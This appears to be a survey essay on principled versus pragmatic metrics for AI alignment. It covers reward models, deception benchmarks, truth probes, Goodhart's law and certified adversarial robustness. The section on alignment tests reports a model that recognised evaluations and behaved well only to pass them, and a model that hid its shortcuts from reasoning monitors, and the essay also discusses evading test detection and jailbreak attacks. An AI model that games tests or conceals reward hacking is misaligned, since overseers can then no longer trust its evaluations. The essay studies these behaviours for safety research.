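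*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) gives a reason why even perfect accuracy may not be enough. Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.50, and another scores them 1 and 0. Both rank the answers correctly, but under the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the first pushes the model toward the better answer only a hundredth as strongly as the second.

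Rescaling the scores would fix that example. It wouldn't help much if a reward model gave nearly equal scores to the answers a language model usually writes, and very different scores only to answers it almost never writes. Razin and colleagues prove that when scores vary little over the model's own answers, training is slow no matter how accurately the reward model ranks them. A less accurate reward model with more varied scores can then produce better results in the same number of steps, which they confirmed with language models of up to 8 billion parameters. High variance alone doesn't make a reward model good, since random scores vary too.

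The result also means that no single ranking of reward models can be right for every developer, because the variance depends on which language model they are training. A developer who only wants to choose the best of several finished answers doesn't have this problem and can rely more on accuracy.

EPIC and STARC don't capture this effect either. They treat a reward given only at the goal as identical to a shaped version that guides the system at every step, although the shaped version may be much easier to learn from. They reflect which policies a reward function favors, not how quickly training finds them. A developer with a fixed budget cares about both, especially because longer training against an imperfect reward model can worsen the real results.

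### Lies and deception

A reward model can score honest answers higher than dishonest ones without anyone having defined honesty. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Belardinelli and colleagues, 2023) proposes a definition of deception, under which an agent deceives someone if it intentionally causes them to believe something false that it doesn't believe itself.

They define belief and intention by behavior so that the definitions can apply to machines. An agent believes a claim if it acts as it would after observing that the claim was true, and would act differently if it had observed that the claim was false. An agent intends an outcome if some other course of action would have served the agent just as well had the outcome been certain anyway.

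Suppose an AI sales assistant tells a customer that a used car's brakes are fine when they are worn, and the customer believes it. If the assistant would also choose this car when instructed to put safety first, it acts as though the brakes are fine, so it is mistaken rather than deceptive. If it would have said the same thing to a customer who already believed the brakes were fine, it probably didn't say it to persuade the customer.

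*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler test of lying:

1. Ask the model about a fact in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, such as writing publicity for a company in trouble.
2. Ask about the same fact in neutral ways, and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief.
3. Count a lie if the first answer contradicts the belief.
4. Compare the belief with the truth separately, as a measure of accuracy.

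This separates lying from ignorance, which older tests such as TruthfulQA tended to mix together. Ren and colleagues found that larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest, a difference that a combined score would have hidden.

Ward's definition and MASK classify some cases differently. If the sales assistant truthfully says that the car passed last year's inspection, in order to make the customer think the brakes are fine now, Ward's definition counts this as deception. MASK records no lie, because the statement doesn't contradict what the assistant believes. But if the assistant lies and the customer doesn't believe it, MASK records a lie, while Ward's definition doesn't count it as deception.

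MASK and Ward's definition also differ on a model that gives the same false answer everywhere, including to neutral questions. MASK would treat the false answer as the model's belief and detect no lie. Ward's definition could expose the lie if the model acted on the truth somewhere else, for instance by refusing to choose the car for a safety-conscious buyer, but researchers would have to think of such a situation.

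Applying Ward's definition in full requires a causal diagram of the situation and knowledge of the agent's goal, and nobody knows a chatbot's goal. The definition is more practical for someone designing a system. Ward and colleagues prove that deception requires the diagram to meet certain conditions. Roughly, the agent must be able to influence the other party's decision, and that decision must matter to the agent's goal. A designer can then change the training objective so that the agent gains nothing by influencing the other party's decisions. In their experiments, this reduced deception in small game-playing agents and in language models. A developer can learn from a MASK score that a model lies, but not which part of the objective to change.

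Benchmarks like MASK have still been more useful for improving existing models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to search for training methods that reduce ten failures, including deception. They chose these failures partly because public benchmarks, such as MASK, existed for them. Each agent proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour, and tried to improve the model's scores without losing much of its general ability.

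The best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark that the agents hadn't optimized for, in long simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. The scores therefore had some predictive validity, which the agents needed to choose between methods. To run the same loop on Ward's definition, an agent would have needed a way to work out each model's goals and beliefs automatically.

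### A search for truth inside the model

Questions about belief would be easier to settle if researchers could read a model's beliefs from its activations. Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to do this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

They turned each question into two statements, one answering "yes" and one answering "no", and recorded the model's activations on both. They then trained a probe to give each statement a probability, p₊ for the "yes" version and p₋ for the "no" version, without telling it any correct answers. Its training minimized

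(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second discourages the probe from satisfying this by answering 50% every time, because that carries a penalty of 0.25 per question, compared with only 0.01 for answers of 90% and 10%.

Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average about four percentage points more accurate than the models' direct answers. It also stayed accurate when prompts led the models to answer incorrectly. These results made the method look promising as a lie detector, at least for questions with known answers.

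Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that many properties besides truth satisfy these conditions. Any yes-or-no feature of a question does, such as whether it mentions an animal. A probe could assign a probability of 100% to "yes" and 0% to "no" when there is an animal, and do the reverse when there isn't. Its answers would be perfectly consistent and confident, so its loss would be zero, although they would have nothing to do with truth. The probe's training also can't distinguish truth from falsehood, since swapping the two leaves the loss unchanged.

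The proof doesn't guarantee that a simple probe will find an irrelevant feature, because the model also has to represent that feature in a way the probe can detect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested whether probes find such features in practice. When they added one of two random words to the end of each text, the probe often learned to detect which word was added. When the text included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probe could learn Alice's opinion instead of the right answer.

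The earlier accuracy benchmark had not revealed this because truth happened to be a prominent feature of its questions. A developer trying to catch a model lying about something nobody can check could not assume that truth would be prominent, and the model may represent what a person would say at least as prominently. Here theory was most useful for criticizing another principled metric. The probe's training treated consistency as nearly sufficient for a set of beliefs to be true, although it is only necessary.

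### How goal-directed is a system?

Ward's definition of intention depends on what an agent wants. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure how strongly the agent wants it, based on the idea that an agent pursues a goal to the extent that assuming the goal helps predict its actions.

For a goal U, they consider policies that act as randomly as possible while achieving a given average level of U. Maximum entropy goal-directedness is how much better the best of these predicts the agent's actions than pure guessing does:

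MEG(π, U) = max over π′ of E[log₂ π′(a | s) − log₂(1/|A|)]

Here |A| is the number of available actions, and the average is over the agent's real behavior under its policy π. Suppose a mouse at a fork can go left or right, and cheese is equally likely to be on either side. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 1 bit per choice. One that does so 90% of the time scores 0.53 bits, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

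When researchers don't know the goal, they can search for the one with the highest score. But they must restrict the search, because if they allow the goal "do exactly what this agent does", every agent with fixed habits gets the maximum score, even one that always turns left. The same difficulty arose for causal abstraction, where a flexible enough map can match any algorithm to any network.

Everitt and colleagues (2025) took a more behavioral approach in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They gave models tasks such as measuring and stacking blocks, and tested each model separately on the skills involved. From the skill tests, they estimated how well the model could do on the whole task if it used its skills fully, then compared that estimate with its actual performance. Most models fell short of the estimate, and telling them to try harder helped only moderately.

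Unlike MacDermott's score, Everitt's test can distinguish a model that isn't trying from one that isn't able. Under MacDermott's score, an agent that wants the cheese but has no sense of smell would look random. But Everitt's test covers only goals that the researchers assign, while MacDermott's can in principle discover a goal that nobody intended. Neither detects a goal that affects behavior only in situations the researchers didn't include. These measures remain research tools, and developers deciding on a release rely more on scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave.

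### Traits that can be too strong or too weak

Many traits that matter for safety are not goals. A model may be too cautious, too reckless, or too willing to answer questions it doesn't understand. Behavioral tests usually report a rate, such as how often the model takes a gamble, but that rate depends on which gambles the test includes.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, adapted item response theory to such traits, which they call propensities. In the ordinary version, more ability always raises the chance of success. In theirs, each question has an ideal band from b₁ to b₂, and the model is likely to succeed if its propensity θ falls inside:

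P(success) = c × σ(k(θ − b₁)) × σ(k(b₂ − θ))

As before, σ converts log-odds into a probability. The slope k depends on the width of the band, and c makes the probability 1 at the band's midpoint. With a band from −2 to 4 and the paper's basic slope of 1, the chance of success is 100% at the midpoint of 1, about 52% at either edge and 20% one unit beyond either edge. If the band has no upper limit, the formula reduces to the usual one for ability.

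This is more systematic than counting gambles, but no theorem requires the curve to have this shape. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues adjusted the slope so that the edges would be near 50%. GPT-4.1 then set the band for each question by following written guidelines.

They measured four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, extraversion, and answering beyond one's knowledge. Telling models to be more or less risk-averse, for instance, usually moved the estimate in the right direction, but the model Nemotron hardly responded to instructions about introversion. In another case, the estimate for o1 was −13.7 on a scale meant to run from −3 to 3, with an error of 393, which suggests the answers contained too little information to fit the curve.

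To test whether propensities improve predictions, the researchers predicted success on six existing benchmarks from the abilities each question demands, with and without propensity bands. When they trained the predictor on five benchmarks and tested it on the sixth, adding the bands raised average AUROC by 0.019, with gains for 10 of 12 models. AUROC is the chance that the predictor ranks a random success above a random failure, so the gain amounts to about two more correct rankings in every hundred. On new questions from the benchmarks used in training, the gain was only 0.0015 and could easily have been chance.

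The gain was larger on unfamiliar benchmarks, where Leo Gao would expect a good theory to help. But the predictor used the question labels and not the curve itself, so the result is more direct evidence for the labels than for the formula. A useful control would add labels for a trait that can't matter, such as color preference, and test whether they help just as much. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues left color preference out of this comparison.

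### Why traits spread during training

A score for a trait doesn't explain where the trait came from. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that reinforcement learning can make a trait more common without rewarding it, and that the change follows an equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be the trait score of an output, and let ω be the output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If each output's trait score is fixed, the average level T of the trait changes by

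ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

This is the Price equation without its second term, which accounts for changes in the trait score of the same output. The score can change when researchers measure a trait from a model's activations, because training may change how the model represents the trait.

Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and 60% of the flattering answers are correct, compared with 40% of the others. Training rewards only correctness, and one step makes correct answers 10% more likely and wrong ones 10% less likely. Flattering answers become 2% more likely on average (0.6 × 1.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 1.02), so flattery rises from 50% to 51% of answers. This increase of 0.01 equals the covariance between whether an answer flatters and the factor by which training multiplies its probability.

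Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that solved arithmetic problems while a user suggested an answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct, and they varied how often the user's suggestion was right. Their running total of covariances closely matched the measured change in how often wrong suggestions swayed the model.

The match shows that the covariance could be estimated from a limited number of samples. It is weaker evidence for the theory than it might seem, because the equation is true by definition for any training step. The equation also uses the probabilities after the step, so it accounts for a change that has already happened. A developer could use it to notice that flattery is spreading, but regularly testing the model for flattery would reveal that too. Someone still has to choose a test for which answers count as flattering.

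To prevent a trait from spreading, developers need to know what in training favors it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team tested it on several models and training setups. They aim to explain misaligned traits with measurements instead of arguments, so that developers can change the cause rather than train away the symptom.

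The framework appeared on December 3, 2026, too recently for there to be a record of decisions based on it. One way to judge it would be to use it to choose between two changes to a training run, make the same choice using a behavioral benchmark, and then train separately with each change to see which leaves less of the unwanted trait.

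## Do principled metrics survive optimization better?

A developer who chooses between training runs by their scores on a behavioral benchmark is optimizing for that benchmark, even if no run trains on it directly. John Wentworth makes the strongest argument for principled metrics, which is that an exact definition can still capture what it is meant to measure under this kind of optimization. Alignment researchers have had few chances to test this claim. Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers have had more, because they measure resistance to attack both by experiment and by proof.

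### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways in which optimization can break the link between a metric and a goal:

- Regressional: the metric is the goal plus some noise, so picking high scores also picks lucky noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. The tallest players will usually be good, but not as good as their height suggests.
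- Extremal: optimization reaches a range where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its design allows, so its readings stop matching the damage.
- Causal: someone changes the metric without changing the goal. A teacher who raises students' test scores by hand has taught them nothing.
- Adversarial: someone else exploits the metric for their own ends. In a story about colonial India, the British paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it.

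Regressional failure affects every imperfect metric, but it is fairly mild. Suppose a score equals true quality plus independent noise, both follow bell curves, and quality has three times the variance of the noise. Then three quarters of any gain in the score is real. Selecting harder on the score wastes some effort but never makes the result worse.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether optimization becomes useless or harmful depends on the metric's most extreme errors. If huge overestimates are common enough, an intensive search finds mainly outputs whose scores are far too high. Checking a metric in advance is therefore difficult, because an ordinary test sample contains very few of these errors.

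### How far can developers push a reward model?

Gao and colleagues measured the damage with models from the GPT-3 generation. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on its outputs, optimized a language model's answers against the smaller models, and used the large one to check whether the answers had improved.

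They described the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original. One way to optimize is best-of-n, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. The other is reinforcement learning. The true reward R followed a different curve for each:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

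Here α sets how fast the answers improve at first, and β sets how fast the improvement wears off. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n does best at d = 2, which means choosing from about 150 answers. At d = 4 the gain is gone, but getting there would take about 24 million answers.

The researchers tried several formulas and kept the ones that fitted best, rather than deriving them from a theorem. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. A pragmatic approach thus succeeded at extrapolation, where Leo Gao later argued that theory should help most. But he and his coauthors also warned that the curves might break down once models were capable enough to manipulate the reward model, which would be an adversarial failure. They attributed the eventual decline, which was slower for larger reward models,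 mainly to extremal failure.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model, although a simple quadratic in d fits about as well.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, then derived a limit from theory. In their model, the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and developers learn about it only from M comparisons between pairs of answers. A share p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. The gain in true quality is then at most

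σ √( 2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)} )

where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The first term inside the minimum explains why Gao's curves rise roughly with the square root of the divergence. The second reflects the fact that M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and nobody can reliably pick out a good answer that no comparison covered.

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the logarithm is 8.7, so the limit is about 4.2σ, and allowing a divergence above 8.7 nats can't raise it. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit by only 12%. In experiments where a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for people, a formula of this form explained 97–99% of the variation.

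This theory is useful because a developer can use it to work out how much optimization a given amount of feedback can support. But it doesn't make the reward model harder to exploit, and it assumes the judge's preferences are correct. To see whether a principled metric lasts longer than a pragmatic one, we need a case where people have tried to defeat both.

### Attacks on image classifiers

An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel an image by changing the pixels so slightly that people don't notice. Most attacks use the gradient to calculate which small change would raise the classifier's error most, make that change, and repeat. Researchers usually test a defense by running known attacks and counting how many images the classifier still gets right. That count can easily overstate how robust the defense is, because someone may invent a better attack.

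Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from one conference, none of which came with a proof. Seven of them worked by making the gradient useless. For example, a defense might first clean up the image with a step that has no usable gradient, leaving the attack no direction to follow. The researchers got around this by ignoring the cleaning step when calculating the gradient. They completely defeated six defenses, reducing each one's accuracy to below 10%, and partly defeated a seventh.

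The other two defenses used adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked images. The better one still classified 47% of images correctly under attack, and its designers' claims held up. They had already run the checks that Athalye and colleagues recommend for spotting a faulty attack. One check lets the attacker change the image without limit. If the attack still fails sometimes, it is faulty, because a competent attacker could replace the whole image.

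The study is therefore stronger evidence against careless experiments than against experiments in general. It also left out two defenses from the same conference that had proofs, so it didn't compare the two approaches directly.

### A guarantee against every attack

A year later, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee that works for any classifier. They add random noise to an image many times, classify each noisy copy, and return the most common answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, the most common answer has probability p_A, and the runner-up has probability p_B. Then no change to the image smaller than

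R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this gives

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

The proof works because altering the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and after a small shift the old and new clouds still overlap heavily. In this example, a shift of 0.3 can't lower the probability of the winning answer from 90% to below 75%, and lowering it to 50% takes a shift of at least 0.64. The argument doesn't depend on how the attacker finds the change, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

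A distance of 0.64 lets an attacker change about 1,000 pixels by 5 brightness levels each, out of 255. Accuracy falls considerably at larger radii, as shown by these results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier gets right and provably still gets right after any change within the radius.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack |
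|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

An ordinary network that Athalye and colleagues used classified 78% of ImageNet photographs correctly without an attack. The accuracy in the table is about 11 percentage points lower even at the smallest radius.

The guarantee also covers only changes that are small by one measure of distance, the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. Rotating a photograph slightly can move it much further than 3 by this measure. Cohen and colleagues prove that their radius can't be enlarged without knowing more about the classifier, because for any change beyond it, some classifier with the same probabilities would give a different answer.

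Despite these drawbacks, the certificate would have been the better guide for choosing a defense against small pixel changes. The certified accuracy is lower, but a new attack can't reduce it. Someone who relied on the accuracy figures that designers reported in early 2018 would probably have picked a defense that soon failed.

### An estimate of a bound

The CLEVER score had a theorem behind it too, but it was much easier to fool. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, start from a correct result about slopes. If a classifier scores the right answer above another by some margin, and that margin can't shrink faster than L per unit of change to the image, then an attacker needs a change of at least

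margin / L

to make the other answer win. With a margin of 2 and a steepest slope of 4, no change smaller than 0.5 can succeed.

Nobody can calculate the steepest slope near an image for a large network. Weng and colleagues therefore estimate it from the slopes at randomly chosen points, using extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for the largest values in a sample. Their score agreed well with the results of strong attacks on several networks, so it had some predictive validity.

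Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, described a simple way to inflate a network's CLEVER score. Suppose a developer rounds every pixel to one of 255 levels before passing the image to a fragile network. The output now changes in tiny jumps, and its slope is zero almost everywhere. CLEVER's random sampling finds only these zero slopes, so the network is rated as extremely robust, although it is as fragile as before.

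Weng and colleagues' theorem excludes sudden jumps, but it allows the very steep, narrow ramps that Goodfellow used in their place. If the ramps are narrow enough, sampling will almost certainly miss them. In Goodfellow's words, "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." A user with a good score gets no warning that sampling has missed the ramps.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that the method samples many points and avoids one common cause of vanishing gradients, so it will often escape regions where the gradient is misleading. It treats steps such as rounding as a separate problem that requires extending the method. The extension may fix the known counterexample, but users still have to worry that there are others.

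Randomized smoothing also relies on sampling, so sampling alone doesn't explain CLEVER's failure. Smoothing estimates how often a classifier gives an answer, and the statistics used for opinion polls limit the error in that estimate. CLEVER estimates a maximum slope, and even a thousand samples with small slopes can't rule out a much steeper one between them. A theorem's guarantee is useful only if someone can calculate or safely bound every quantity in it. If one of those quantities is a guess, the metric is only inspired by theory and needs as much testing as an ad hoc one.

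### Certificates in 2026

Certificates have improved, but they still require a lot of computation or are weak by everyday standards. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds networks in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, so the steepest slope has a known limit. The guarantee needs only one run of the network and no sampling. Scaling up to 2 billion parameters raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 to 22.4%, from 14.2% for an earlier network of this type. Accuracy without an attack was 41.0%. Randomized smoothing had already achieved higher accuracy in 2019, both certified and without an attack, although its guarantee allows for a small chance of sampling error.

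Smoothing typically takes about 2,000 runs per image, which is often too slow for real use. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, cut the certification step to a single run by weakening the guarantee. The weaker guarantee limits how often the system approves an answer that an attacker has changed, for instance to 5% of inputs on average, rather than covering each image. At a small radius of 0.14, their method approved 56% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 70% for full smoothing.

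The guarantee that is easier to obtain assumes that the original images, before any attack, come from the same source as the calibration images. It also allows all the mistakes to fall on one type of image. That might be acceptable for a website that filters holiday photos, but probably not for a hospital if the mistakes could all concern one disease.

Text is harder because Gaussian noise can't be added to a word. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) notes this problem and proposes randomly removing parts of the text instead. Any such guarantee still requires a limit on how much the attacker may change. An attack that adds a few strange tokens to a harmful request can stay within a small limit, but rewriting the whole request as a story goes far beyond any small limit.

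### Alignment tests under pressure

The tests that developers use for alignment have no comparable protection. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 got its 0% misalignment rate by recognizing the tests and choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers partly suppressed this awareness, they measured a rate of about 8%. The true rate could be higher, because the suppression was incomplete, or lower, because it is hard to verify that suppressing awareness doesn't itself cause some of the bad behavior.

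This resembles adversarial Goodhart more than anything in Gao's curves. The model only had to behave differently when it recognized a test, not get an unusually high score on a flawed reward model. A larger set of equally recognizable tests would have given the same reassuring result.

Google reported a different failure in October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who counted only openly discussed shortcuts would have overestimated the improvement. This is close to the teacher changing grades by hand, because the penalty acted on the evidence of a shortcut as well as the shortcut itself. Google cites the result as a reason not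 to penalize what models write in their reasoning.

Both cases show pragmatic metrics failing under optimization, but neither included a principled metric for comparison. A principled origin would not necessarily have helped. Training loss has an exact definition, yet a developer can raise it without making the model less useful. The EPIC distance, which compares reward functions, gave its best score to "Mirage", a reward designed to get a misleadingly good score. In these two examples, the definition was sound for what it measured, but either that was not quite what people cared about or the sample was too narrow.

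### What would a guarantee of alignment need?

Smoothing gives a guarantee because it defines failure exactly, as a change in the answer, and the radius sets an exact limit on what the attacker may do. Alignment generally lacks both an exact definition of failure and an exact limit on the attacker. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that researchers use many definitions of alignment, some of them incompatible. In practice they mostly study whether a system behaves as intended, because nobody knows what coherent goals, if any, today's models have.

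*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that any guarantee of alignment must specify the tasks it covers, the changes in conditions it allows and the resources available to the system. Even when a guarantee specifies all three, someone has to decide which outcomes count as failures.

Even if people could agree on that for one narrow kind of harm, they would still need to connect behavior in tests to behavior in use. The overlap argument behind smoothing suggests how. If no method could correctly tell test conversations from real ones more than 55% of the time, where guessing is right 50% of the time, a model's rate of harm in real use could exceed its rate in tests by at most 10 percentage points (2 × 55% − 100%). This limit would hold regardless of the model's goals or how it works. If the best method were right 90% of the time, the difference could be as large as 80 points.

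The requirement is severe, because keeping the difference below one in a thousand means that even the best possible detector can be right no more than 50.05% of the time. Testers can show that a particular detector does badly, but this doesn't show that every detector would, so they would be in the same position as CLEVER's users. Real conversations also change after release, when people find new uses for a model.

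*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) confirms that the field lacks a general theory with useful guarantees that links the objective developers train on to the one they care about. It proposes reducing alignment to generalization, which would make a large body of mathematics available. But most generalization bounds assume that new data come from the same source as the training data, and a model that recognizes tests can exploit that assumption.

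The closest existing result is probably the STARC bound, which, like smoothing, covers every policy that training might find. But to use it, developers would need to know how far their reward is from the true reward. They could estimate this distance from examples, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that an error can look small on the tested examples and be much larger for the policies that optimization reaches.

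Some researchers think a general guarantee is impossible. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that no universal procedure can certify the safety of highly expressive systems infallibly, completely and tractably. "Completely" means that the procedure must approve every safe system. Randomized smoothing doesn't meet that standard, because it refuses to certify many answers that no attack could change, but it is still useful. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) is also pessimistic about general verification but accepts that restricted systems and properties may be easier to verify.

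Developers may therefore get further with narrower claims. *Alignment Plausibility* (2026) distinguishes three arguments for releasing a system: it can't cause harm, outside controls prevent it from causing harm, or people can trust it not to. Researchers are least able to support the third argument, which a measure of alignment is supposed to provide.

Outside controls can be much easier to state exactly. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes attaching a proof to each of an AI agent's important actions, showing that the action satisfies a written rule. The paper acknowledges that such a proof doesn't show that the rule captures what is safe or ethical. For instance, a bank could prove that its agent never made a payment above $1,000 and still not know whether the agent had sent $900 to a fraudster.
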